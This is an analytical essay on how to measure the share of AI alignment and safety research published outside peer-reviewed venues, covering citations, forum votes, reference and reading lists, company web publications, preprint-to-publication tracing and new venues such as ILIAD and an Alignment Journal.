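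The study's website has an experimental trend line for arXiv, separate from the main analysis. Dividing the conference count by an arXiv count would not give the reviewed share, because some accepted papers never appear on arXiv and many preprints pass review at other venues. Calculating that share would require matching the two sets paper by paper. Matching by title alone would wrongly count preprints as unreviewed if they still had their old titles. This could affect the 45 ICML papers whose titles changed, which made up about 8% of the conference's 2026 safety papers if ICML supplied safety papers in proportion to its size.

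## Measuring influence through citations, reference lists and reading lists

The counts so far mostly give every work the same weight. Someone who wants to know where the field's important ideas came from needs the outside share of the influential work, which can be very different. Suppose a small subject has four works: a forum post with 60 citations, a preprint with 20, and two conference papers with 10 each. Half of the works are outside peer-reviewed venues, but weighting by citations raises the outside share to 80%. If the citation index doesn't cover the post, 20 of the remaining 40 citations go to the preprint, and the share is back at 50%.

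### Citations to forum posts

Most citation counts leave out forum posts. In a discussion of the 2020 bibliography, Riedel said that these posts don't collect citations on Google Scholar and suggested using comments and upvotes to find the notable ones.

According to the thread *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a Google Scholar search found about 48 items from the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant suggested that Google had found the posts because academics had cited them in their articles. The listings often had the wrong titles, because Google Scholar guesses a page's title and author unless the page contains hidden tags that supply them. A forum developer was willing to add the tags, but pointed out that most posts aren't academic and that many users write under pseudonyms. The thread gives no total for how often anyone had cited the listed items.

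*Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* is a complaint that neither site had an easy way to cite a post in an academic paper. In the replies, the owner of a personal website described getting it into Google Scholar with a few tags. The owner still had to merge entries occasionally, because Google Scholar sometimes treated citations of one page as citations of several works. Splitting citations this way can make an indexed post look less influential than it is.

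LessWrong has figures for links between its own posts. A reply to the user question *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles* pointed to a one-time analysis from late 2023. Such links show which posts other forum writers build on, but not whether anyone at a university has read them.

Nobody appears to have published a count of scholarly citations to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, although it wouldn't be hard to make one. The LSE Impact Blog's *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere* (2017) did something similar for the London School of Economics' own blogs, using Scopus data from April 2017 to find where publications had cited their posts. Scopus would be a poor choice for alignment because it would miss citations in preprints. Searching the reference lists of arXiv papers for the forums' web addresses would find more, but would still undercount the forums' influence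 because academic authors don't always cite the posts they use.

Citation counts can miss company research too. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* would have given Anthropic no influence if the study had not added papers from company websites. The study also filled in missing citation counts from other sources and divided credit by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations.

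On that basis, five companies had 119,845 citations for 1,527 papers on generative AI, and six American universities had 78,858 for 3,578 papers. That works out to about 78 citations per paper for the companies and 22 for the universities. For safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Counting each work once therefore seems to understate the companies' influence. The figures don't separate company papers that passed peer review from those that didn't, but if the two groups are cited about equally often, weighting by citations would raise the measured share of the literature outside peer-reviewed venues.

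Citation counts also favor older works, which have had longer to collect citations. A paper on the edge of the subject can get many citations from people who don't care about alignment, and Riedel and Deibel warned that such papers could dominate their 2020 lists of most-cited works.

### Votes

Votes cover the posts that citation indexes miss, and they arrive within days instead of years. But they come only from people who use the forum, and mostly from those who were reading when the post appeared. A post from a year when the site had more readers will tend to have a higher score, whatever its quality. A post that many people can follow will also tend to outscore a difficult piece of mathematics that twenty specialists rely on. Academic citations can come from outside a site's regular readership. The LSE Impact Blog describes academics who regularly cite the school's blogs, several of whom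 called themselves only sporadic readers.

There is also no set rate for converting votes into citations. If a researcher defined the influential literature as the 100 highest-voted posts and the 100 most-cited papers, posts would make up half of it only because the researcher chose equal numbers. With 50 posts and 150 papers, they would make up a quarter. Votes can rank posts against each other, which helps in choosing which ones to read, but they can't determine the forum's share of the influential literature.

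### A database that grew from 350 papers

Another approach is to look for works that are connected to papers people already consider important. In April 2026 a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety announced a database meant to contain every paper on the subject since 2020. It grew by snowballing, with Claude, Anthropic's language model, doing most of the reading:

1. The compiler asked Claude to find as many AI safety papers as it could, along with existing lists of them. This produced about 350 papers.
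2. The compiler gathered every paper that cited at least three of the 350, about 8,000 in all.
3. Claude picked out the ones that it judged with confidence to be about AI safety, about 3,000.
4. Claude read those papers, wrote summaries, added tags, and recorded details such as authors and year.

The database had close to 4,000 papers when its compiler announced it, but the steps account for only about 3,350. The compiler doesn't explain the rest in the announcement. Some may have come from readers, who can submit missing papers.

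The compiler says that blog posts and anything without an arXiv entry are underrepresented, and that the result depends on the starting papers. The second step, which looks for work that cites those papers, explains much of this. A new arXiv paper that cites three of the starting papers becomes a candidate, but a forum post that links to four of them probably doesn't, because citation indexes rarely record the links in a post.

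Posts would be at a disadvantage even if the indexes did record those links, because posts tend to cite fewer works. If a text has $n$ references and each has an independent probability $q$ of being on the starting list, the probability that it reaches the threshold of three is

$$P=1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$$

If $q$ is 5% (an invented figure), a paper with 50 references has a 46% chance of becoming a candidate, compared with about 1% for a post with 10 links. The rule therefore favours academic papers, which nearly always have longer bibliographies than posts.

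The search also covered only works that cite the starting papers, not the works those papers cite. All 350 could have cited the same forum post from 2019 and it still wouldn't have entered the database, since a text from 2019 can't cite the three starting papers, which came later. Early papers can be missed for the same reason. The compiler was certain that some were missing, especially from 2020 and 2021, and attributed this to a bias towards recent work.

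So inclusion in this database shows that a paper draws on the starting list, but not that it is influential. The compiler didn't think most of the papers were influential in any useful sense, and guessed that the majority were written to advance academic careers and did little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If that is right, a plain count exaggerates how much academic papers contribute, but this is the impression of someone who had spent about a month in the field. Claude also scored each paper for novelty and applicability, though the compiler advised against putting much weight on the scores.

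Somebody could extract the reference lists of all 4,000 papers in the database and count how often they cite LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or a company's website. That would show which unreviewed works academic safety researchers use.

### A network of co-authors

Influence can also pass between people who work together. To find out how separate the safety and ethics fields were, Roytburg and Miller built a co-authorship network from 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. The network excluded people with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

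Their main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both, which is consistent if the only links counted are those within safety, within ethics and between the two. For every 100 links between the fields, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That gives 277 of 377 (73.5%) for safety, 214 of 314 (68.2%) for ethics and 491 of 591 (83.1%) overall.

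This has no category for links to authors who work on both subjects, who make up 2,328 of the 4,564 (51%) by the paper's own classification. The calculation either dropped them or assigned each of them to one side. If it dropped them, the 83.1% describes only authors who work on one subject and overstates how separate the two fields are.

The other results are also mixed. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on very few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with the two subjects. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which points to some separation. But the figure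 for pairs within ethics was lower still, at 15.0%, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author.

Roytburg and Miller's author network cannot register forum posts. Every point in it is a person with at least two conference papers, and every link is a shared conference paper, so two people who wrote ten Alignment Forum posts together and published nothing else would not appear. Roytburg and Miller also chose not to use citations, which they considered a noisy sign of how people receive a work. Even a post cited by hundreds of the 6,442 papers would therefore not have affected the network.

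### What two reference lists contain

Roytburg and Miller themselves cite a 2022 Alignment Forum post for the distinction between outer and inner alignment, a basic idea in the field. Their reference list names the forum as the author instead of the person who wrote the post, so a count by author would miss it.

Reference lists are a fairly good measure of influence because they show what researchers relied on when they wrote, though authors also cite what referees expect to see. The table classifies two lists by the venue printed in each entry: the full list from *Mind the Gap!* and the first 50 references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a large assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI. Anything in a named journal or a volume of proceedings counts as peer-reviewed, including one paper from a workshop's proceedings, but magazines don't.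 All totals are calculated from the printed lists.

| Venue printed in the entry | *Mind the Gap!* | International report, first 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | 15 | 6 |
| Conference or workshop proceedings | 6 | 4 |
| arXiv or another preprint server | 9 | 22 |
| No venue, only a title and date | 7 | 0 |
| Alignment Forum | 1 | 0 |
| AI company's website or code repository | 2 | 16 |
| Book or book chapter | 5 | 1 |
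| Talks, news, magazines, blogs, theses, institutional reports | 11 | 1 |
| Bibliographic data files | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 50 |

Excluding the two data files, 35 of the 56 works (63%) in *Mind the Gap!* are outside peer-reviewed venues, as are 40 of the 50 (80%) in the international report. Both shares could be too high, because a work listed only as an arXiv preprint may have been published in a peer-reviewed venue later. If every preprint and every entry without a venue had passed peer review, the shares would be 34% and 36%.

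The two lists also come from very different kinds of writing. The international report has 1,451 references, according to BISI's briefing on it, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so these 50 are about 3% of the total. Many of the 50 are technical descriptions of particular AI models, which companies publish themselves. A later chapter on misalignment could easily have a different mix of sources.

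*Mind the Gap!* introduces AI safety in one passage and AI ethics in another, so the works cited in each can be compared. The safety passage cites 13 works, none of them listed with a journal or proceedings. They are four arXiv papers, three papers listed without a venue, two books, a TED talk, a Medium blog post, a Google web page and the Alignment Forum post. The ethics passage cites 18 works, 11 of them listed with a peer-reviewed venue.

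Later publication is unlikely to explain all of this difference. Even if all seven safety papers with uncertain status had passed review, 6 of the 13 safety works (46%) would still be outside peer-reviewed venues, compared with at most 7 of the 18 ethics works (39%). These counts come from one paper by two people and are only an illustration, but they are what one would expect if safety research had drawn more of its basic ideas from unreviewed writing than AI ethics had.

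Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside "industry-affiliated" references. A reference gets an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it, or if more than half of its authors work for such a company. Of the first 50 references, 33 have an asterisk, of which 16 are on company sites and 17 are on arXiv.

The asterisk shows who may have had an interest in the results, not whether referees assessed the work, so a university preprint has no asterisk but a company paper in refereed proceedings should have one. The marking also seems uneven. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk, although it came mostly from Google researchers. None of the 33 marked entries names a peer-reviewed venue, perhaps partly because the report's compilers looked less closely at who had written conference and journal papers.

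### Reading lists

A reading list records what someone thinks other people should know, so it can include a forum post as easily as a journal article. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research group Arb, is close to a reading list for the whole technical field. Its compilers went through every arXiv paper on alignment, all Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter, then arranged about 800 links by research agenda. They spent about two hours on each entry and described themselves as non-specialists in nearly all of it. The first edition, in 2023, had about 200 links. The compilers attribute the increase partly to the field's growth and partly to searching harder.

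The review gives the number of outputs for each agenda but no totals by venue. It lists 22 outputs on control, whereas the study of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS found nine control papers from 2019 to mid-2026. If both used the term the same way, at least 13 of the 22 had not appeared in those conferences' main proceedings. Some of these may have passed review at other venues, and the conference study may have labelled others differently, so 13 isn't a count of unreviewed works.

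Anyone who wants to classify the 800 links should open each one. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers, reported that three outputs in its section had working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique led to a placeholder address. The commenter suspected that the review accidentally included text from a language model. The compilers told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had noted where they used language models.

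Course reading lists are smaller and more selective than reference lists. Teachers choose texts that beginners can understand in an evening, which favours a clear blog post over the paper it explains. If a course assigns a company's web summary of research that later passed peer review at a conference, a count based on links would classify the reading as unreviewed. Courses also keep using old texts that work well in class. A course run by people from the forums will probably assign more forum posts than one in a computer science department. A fair count would need to include both kinds of course and trace each reading back to the research behind it.

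## Laboratory web publications and preprints that are later reviewed

Much of the company research in those reference lists is on company websites or arXiv. Some of it later passes peer review at a conference or journal, and some only ever appears on the company's site. Anyone tallying this research has to decide what counts as one publication, then find out whether referees ever accepted it.

### Eighty papers from three companies

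*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), surveys the safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI so that funders can avoid paying for work the companies would do anyway. It covers papers published from January 2022 to July 2024 that were on one of the companies' websites or whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. The papers also had to be relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

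The team read through the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search arXiv for titles containing certain safety terms. They then judged each paper by its title and abstract, reading further when in doubt, and put it in the one category that fitted best.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better ways of training systems on people's preferences) | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
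| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design (systems built to be safe, for instance with formal proofs) | 2 |
| Unlearning (making a model worse at dangerous tasks) | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |
| Total | 80 |

The method Delaney and colleagues describe has no step for recording peer review, so the share of these 80 papers published outside peer-reviewed venues is unknown. One person could find out in a day or two by looking them up.

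Small technical faults can substantially change a corpus of this size. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a web summary of an earlier version, lists 61 papers in eight categories. An error in the code had excluded relevant arXiv papers. Correcting it added at least 19 papers, about a quarter of the final list, and reduced the number of empty categories from three to two.

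Delaney and colleagues treated work published only on a company's website as eligible if the site presented it as a paper. They excluded research that companies kept private or shared in some form other than a paper. They thought this exclusion could be a significant limitation, because a company may withhold a result that would help competitors or attackers, or may not want the trouble of writing a paper.

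### Conmy's objection

Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected to the map in the comments under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post that linked to it. Conmy estimated that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output from the period and said it wrongly labelled two other papers as interpretability.

Delaney replied that Conmy had looked at labels generated by GPT-4o, a language model, and that the team had since reviewed them. The final version listed one of the two papers under "safety by design" and the other under "enhancing human feedback". That answers the complaint about labels, though Delaney accepted that some papers could reasonably go in more than one category.

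The complaint about omissions was stronger. Conmy listed three missing papers, two more that would belong if interpretability were defined as loosely as human feedback was, and two blog posts. Delaney explained that neither search had found most of the papers, because their titles lacked the keywords and the company's website didn't link to them. He acknowledged the limitation but declined to add them, because correcting only one company's list would make the comparison between companies unfair.

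That decision was reasonable for comparing companies, but it doesn't solve the coverage problem. Keyword searches easily miss safety papers whose titles describe their method and not their purpose, and the search may also have missed papers from the other two companies this way. A few missing papers can greatly change the shares in a small category. According to the map's text, Anthropic accounts for 12 of 17 interpretability papers, or 71%, although the table lists 19 papers. Adding all seven of Conmy's items to the 17 would lower Anthropic's share to 50%.

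The map included Anthropic's Circuit Updates, a collection of short research notes, and Conmy considered the two Google DeepMind blog posts to be of comparable standard. Delaney replied that Anthropic's website linked to Circuit Updates as a "paper", and that he preferred to let each company decide what it called a paper. This avoids arguments, but it means that a label on a web page can determine whether a note enters the corpus. Google DeepMind's posts were also on the Alignment Forum, so they count as forum posts, while Anthropic's notes count as laboratory web publications. If a researcher includes only laboratory web publications, Google DeepMind will appear to publish fewer unreviewed notes than it does.

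### Other rules for company research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* uses a broader rule, counting all research posts on the Anthropic and OpenAI websites except those that only duplicate a paper. It excludes product promotion and system cards, which are documents in which a company describes a new model and how it tested it. Stein-Perlman's own spreadsheet, announced in *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, builds partly on the IAPS data and includes research that isn't in paper form. But it mostly omits collaborations with outside researchers, and Stein-Perlman called it "currently unreliable".

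Google DeepMind co-authored far more of the safety papers at the three machine learning conferences than it led. A rule based on the first author, like the one Delaney and colleagues used for arXiv, would miss many of the papers led by others. Papers with university co-authors may be more likely to go to a conference, in which case leaving them out would raise the share of the companies' work that appears outside peer-reviewed venues.

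System cards are hard to classify because they aren't written as research papers but often contain safety experiments that a company reports nowhere else. *Real-World Gaps* excludes them from its data, but its reference list includes OpenAI's o1 system card twice, under consecutive numbers, as an arXiv preprint. A search of arXiv would find that card but not the cards that companies post only on their own sites. It seems best to put system cards in a separate class and calculate the share of the literature outside peer-reviewed venues with and without them.

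### One result in several forms

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2026, is a web publication that closely resembles a journal article. It introduces the "Jacobian lens", a way of reading the intermediate states of a language model. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in that layer's state would alter the words the model produces later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They can then rank the words that a particular state tends to lead to. They use the method to argue that models have a small set of internal representations that they can report on and reason with, as one theory in neuroscience proposes for the human brain.

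The article has detailed methods, many experiments and a section on limitations, but as of early October 2026 it appears to have neither an arXiv version nor a refereed one, though one could exist under a different title. Anthropic's companion piece *A global workspace in language models* (2026), dated 6 July, is a shorter account for general readers. Another companion piece, Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, collects responses from invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. It includes a partial replication, and commentators mention that the article was still changing, partly because of their questions.

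The article remains outside peer review because the company chose the commentators and they could not reject it, although some conference papers get less scrutiny. A program that collected every page would count this one result as three unreviewed publications.

A search restricted to arXiv would make the opposite mistake by missing the article that introduced the Jacobian lens but including later work that used it. For example, it would find the preprint *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which applied the method to models from other developers, including Qwen3.6-27B. A commenter on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which announced the database that grew from 350 papers, said that the Transformer Circuits papers are also missing from arXiv or there only in limited form.

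Sometimes a paper's arXiv version appears after its web version. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered a model's internal state to represent a concept, such as poetry, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), two Claude models detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. The arXiv copy of Lindsey's paper dates from January 2026, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites it as "Lindsey (2025)", the year of the web version. The same research can therefore be dated to either year, depending on the version used.

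The rule for merging a preprint with its conference version also applies here, so the web article, summary, preprint and any refereed version count as one result, dated by the earliest version. In an invented example, a company publishes 20 results, each as a web article with a separate summary. It also puts 12 of them on arXiv, and conferences accept 6 of those. Counting every version separately gives 58 records, of which 52 (90%) are unreviewed, while grouping the versions gives 20 results, of which 14 (70%) are unreviewed.

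Grouping versions of the same work still requires judgment. A long web article might report ten experiments, and the conference version only three of them. Counting the whole article as peer-reviewed would include seven experiments that reviewers never checked. When the difference is that large, those seven could reasonably count as a second, unreviewed work.

### Tracing preprints to journals and conferences

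Finding the reviewed version of a preprint is difficult. In *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023), Lin, Yu and colleagues searched in three steps for published versions of 141,961 computer science papers first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. They collected their data between July and October 2019.

They first checked each arXiv record for a DOI or venue name. If a record had neither, they searched for its title in Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, and DBLP, an index of computer science publications. They counted a match only if the preprint's first author was also an author of the published paper. Finally, they used a language model to look for papers whose titles had changed. The table shows how the result depends on where the search stops, and the values in its last column are calculated.

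| Evidence used | Preprints found to be published | Preprints that seem unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| DOI or venue in the arXiv record | 28.7% | 71.3% |
| The above, plus an identical title elsewhere | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| The above, plus a changed title | 77.1% | 22.9% |

Lin and colleagues' full search found that 77.1% of the preprints had been published, but arXiv's own records identified only 28.7% as published, or 37% of the published papers. Relying on those records alone would have made the unpublished share look three times as large.

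Publication details in a preprint's record also need checking. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that translate a model's internal states into ordinary language. It appeared as a preprint in September 2025, and its arXiv comment field now reads "ICML 2026". Authors write these comments themselves, and a conference's name could refer to one of its workshops, so a careful count would check the proceedings for the paper. A DOI doesn't prove peer review either, because some preprint servers assign DOIs to preprints.

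Preprints commonly change titles. Lin and colleagues describe a paper on detecting rectal cancer in medical images that had a different title in each of its four arXiv versions. Only the last title, *Reducing the Model Variance of Rectal Cancer Segmentation Network*, includes the word "variance", and it omits the phrase "fully convolutional network", which appears in the first three. A program that looks for nearly identical titles could easily miss that these are the same paper.

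Lin and colleagues trained SciBERT, a language model pretrained on scientific text, to estimate how likely two titles were to belong to the same paper. They used pairs of titles from different versions of the same arXiv paper as positive examples. The four titles above give six such pairs. For negative examples, they searched Crossref for a preprint's title and kept results that shared no author with the preprint. They accepted a candidate match if the estimate was above 0.5 and its authors included the preprint's first author.

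It had an accuracy of 0.78 and an F1 score of 0.72 in testing. These figures reveal something about the errors. The author check would reject every negative example, since none of them shared an author. If the scores describe the whole procedure, it therefore made no false matches in the test, and all its errors were missed ones. F1 then depends only on recall, $r$, the proportion of true matches found:

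$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r}=0.72 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx 0.56$$

The accuracy is consistent with this, since missing 44% of the positives in a test with equal numbers of positive and negative pairs gives an accuracy of 0.78. So the procedure seems to have missed more than four in ten of the renamed papers in the test.

If the matching method missed the same proportion of real publications as it did in the test and made no false matches, about 20% of the preprints were published under new titles, rather than the 11.4% it found, and 86% were published in total. But false matches are more likely in real data, because researchers often write several papers on one subject with similar titles, and the test included no pairs of different papers like these. If every changed-title match were wrong, the published share would be 65.7%. The unpublished share could therefore be between about 14% and 34%,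 even before allowing for venues that Crossref and DBLP don't cover.

Comparing abstracts should separate such papers better than comparing titles. Lin and colleagues planned to do this but gave up because few Crossref records had an abstract. The comparison would be easier for alignment papers, since the team behind the conference study already has the titles and abstracts of the accepted papers. A program could compare each preprint's abstract with those of accepted papers that share an author with it, and a person could read the doubtful pairs.

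The 77% figure isn't the chance that a new alignment preprint will pass peer review. Lin and colleagues included papers that were already published when their authors put them on arXiv. They also counted book chapters, about a tenth of the published papers, and a small number of other publications that may not have had referees. Their largest subject was information theory, with more than twice as many papers as machine learning. Alignment research has a different mix of authors and venues, and much of it is more recent.

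The published papers in their data had a median of 10 citations, compared with 1 for the unpublished ones. Weighting preprints by citations would therefore usually lower the share of the literature counted as outside peer review. But a few unpublished papers were very influential. One that described ADADELTA, a method for training neural networks, had over 3,000 citations.

### Why recent years look less reviewed

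Lin and colleagues stopped at 2017 because later preprints might not have had time to get through review. Even so, the share of preprints that they found to be published declined over the decade. They explain that the total number of preprints grew faster than the number published, but this only restates the decline. Later preprints also had less time to be published, which could account for part of the decline. When the team collected the arXiv data, a preprint from January 2008 had been available for more than eleven years, and one from December 2017 for about 19 months.

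Let $F(a)$ be the fraction of preprints that referees accept within $a$ years of posting. For preprints posted at time $y$ and checked at time $t$, the outside share is

$$S_y(t)=1-F(t-y)$$

The table shows how much the delay alone can matter, with invented acceptance rates of 45% after one year, 65% after two, 72% after three and 75% after four.

| Preprints posted in | Outside share, checked January 2027 | Outside share two years after posting |
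|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 25% | 35% |
| January 2024 | 28% | 35% |
| January 2025 | 35% | 35% |
| January 2026 | 55% | Not known until January 2028 |

The rise in the middle column disappears when every paper is followed for the same length of time. Calculating the last column requires each paper's acceptance date, so that acceptances after the two years don't count. The follow-up should start when the work first became public. For Lindsey's paper, starting from the arXiv date would ignore the time it had already spent on the web.

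A fixed follow-up period leaves the latest years without a figure, which is a problem in a field where so much of the work is recent. A longer period catches more of the slow journal papers but leaves out more years. Kaplan–Meier estimation, a method from medical statistics, can use papers with incomplete follow-up. Suppose 100 preprints have been public for two years and another 100 for one year. Referees accept 40 from each group within the first year, so 60% of the 200 remain outside peer-reviewed venues. Referees accept 20 of the 60 remaining older preprints in the second year, so two-thirds of those are still outside. The estimated outside share after two years is 0.60 × 0.67, or 40%. The newer preprints contribute to this estimate through the first-year figure.

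This calculation assumes that the newer preprints will pass peer review in their second year at the same rate as the older ones did. That would be a poor assumption if conferences became much more selective or authors stopped resubmitting rejected papers. Computer science review articles and position papers need a separate calculation because of arXiv's 2025 rule change.

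## New venues for theoretical alignment work

Theoretical research appeared disproportionately on the Alignment Forum in the 2022 corpus, and three leading machine learning conferences accepted only 27 papers on agent foundations between 2019 and mid-2026. Many alignment researchers attribute this to a shortage of suitable journals and conferences. If they are right, a suitable venue should attract theoretical papers and lower the share that lies outside peer-reviewed venues. But if researchers don't submit because papers take too long to write, a new venue will make much less difference. Alignment researchers have started two venues since 2024, which provide some evidence on this question.

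### Papers that were hard to place

*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an Alignment Forum proposal that predates both venues, gave two examples of research that was hard to publish elsewhere. They were *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which is about models that acquire goals during training, and *Logical Induction*, which is about assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. According to the proposal, a paper accepted at NeurIPS would probably get useful reviews, though few would focus on alignment, and one that stayed on arXiv or the forum might get no deep feedback.

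In the comments, a reader named Ryan agreed that work like *Logical Induction* was very hard to publish, but guessed that only about two great papers a year couldn't get into the top AI journals. Ryan wanted to wait until there were more than 20 before starting a new journal, arguing that leading conferences were becoming more open to safety research and that a journal without prestige wouldn't help anyone's career. Another commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers because they had appeared in the existing journal on artificial general intelligence.

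Two papers a year would explain very little of the outside share, since the foundations cluster in the 2022 corpus had 988 works. But Ryan was counting only great papers, and researchers who expect rejection may never submit. A direct test of the explanation would require the number of theoretical papers rejected, which nobody appears to have published.

A third commenter thought the problem would never go away. People who worry about existential risk often pick a subject because universities neglect it, and once it becomes respectable, they and their funders move on. This is partly right, but interpretability is an exception. It is now the largest safety subject at the three conferences, and Anthropic still works on it.

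Ryan's prediction that mainstream venues would open up has partly come true. AAAI announced a special track on alignment for its 2026 conference, and Language Log's *Alignment* reproduced the call for papers. The track has its own section in the published proceedings (AAAI, 2026). Counting the theoretical papers in that section would show whether the track helps the kind of work the proposal was meant to support.

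### The Proceedings of ILIAD

ILIAD (2025), which runs a conference on the mathematics of alignment, repeated the complaint that academic venues were poorly suited to conceptual and long-term research. Its first conference, in Berkeley in 2024, drew about 120 people, and the first issue of its proceedings contained nine papers. The organisers had worried most that too few people would submit, but enough did. This modestly supports the idea that authors lacked a venue, although people who attend a conference on alignment theory are the most likely to send it papers.

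Reviewing went less well. It took more than eight months, and submitters often reviewed work outside their expertise because the organisers assigned each of them two papers at random. The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. For the second issue, tied to the 2025 conference, they planned to pay reviewers and finish within two months.

None of this has changed the share of the literature outside peer-reviewed venues. The proceedings are non-archival, and ILIAD calls the first nine papers "workshop papers", so they count as unreviewed unless an archival venue also accepts them.

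ILIAD's scope rule requires that a topic be worth studying and that no other venue could review it substantially better, which rules out almost all interpretability. A venue with this rule mostly adds review where there was none. The conference is still growing, and ILIAD expected 150 to 200 people at its third meeting, in August 2026.

### The Alignment Journal

*An Alignment Journal*, by Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues (April 2026), describes plans for an archival journal. The managing editors are Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel; Riedel also compiled the 2020 bibliography with Deibel. Eight senior editors decide what to publish, and donors are paying for the first year.

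The Alignment Journal invites papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim could be a theorem, an impossibility result, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The journal also welcomes experiments that test such a claim, and failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain the failure. Accepted papers must be correct, add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at the time.

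The journal's editors will reject benchmark papers, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and interpretability results with no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Much of the safety research at machine learning conferences falls into these categories, so the journal will probably take few papers from those conferences. It will also reject research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, which excludes much forum writing. The journal is unlikely to review governance papers for now.

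Every submission to the journal must already be on a preprint server such as arXiv or PhilPapers, unless the server doesn't take that type of paper. A researcher who has only written a forum post will usually have to turn it into a preprint first. This should make theoretical work easier to find in corpora built from arXiv, even when the journal rejects it.

#### Paid review

The Alignment Journal plans to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review and about $3,000 in total per paper. One possible schedule, in dollars, comes to

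$$P=m(100+20n)+100w+300a$$

where $n$ is the number of pages without appendices and $m$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. The number of weeks by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline is $w$, and $a$ is 1 if the reviewer also writes the public abstract described below. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

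The editors list several risks of paying reviewers. Reviewers may dispute whether their work was excellent, editors may favour their friends, and outsiders may see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some people, including most staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, can't accept payment, so the journal would let them direct the fee to a charity. The 2025 ILIAD proceedings used a cheaper version, at about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors after the conference, so the deadline may have motivated them as much as the money did.

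#### Reviewer abstracts

Each accepted paper will have a second abstract, written by a reviewer, to help readers decide whether to read it. This abstract should cover caveats, weaknesses and earlier work as well as the paper's contents. Authors don't have to endorse it, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors can't agree on the wording. The ILIAD proceedings tried the idea and had very little conflict over wording.

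One of those trial abstracts concerns a paper by Demski on when an agent following a certain decision theory would choose to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, explains that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers who want surprising mathematics may be disappointed. He adds that the framework suits the decision theory Demski set out to study better than it suits rival theories. A reader would have learned none of this from an acceptance alone. The outside share also leaves out such detail, because it treats every accepted paper alike.

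#### Papers so far

In September 2026 the journal was only beginning to invite submissions of selected papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It has given no figures for papers received or reviewed, and there is no sign that it had published any by early October. The journal intends to list manuscripts under review on its homepage, so outsiders should soon be able to count them.

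### Whether authors want review

A journal can't help people who don't want to submit to one. In an argument on LessWrong, a university researcher said they had urged people outside academia to send their work to machine learning conferences, but were told that this took a lot of effort and that those people already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The researcher answered that they were missing strangers with useful expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. Since nobody could find the time, the researcher concluded that funders should require grantees to produce work that outsiders could follow.

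A supporter who writes for both journals and forums added that it is easy to mistake a post for progress when referees would quickly find that it is incomplete or repeats work the author hadn't heard of. Another reader gave the example of people on the forum applying the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models as if nobody had thought of it before.

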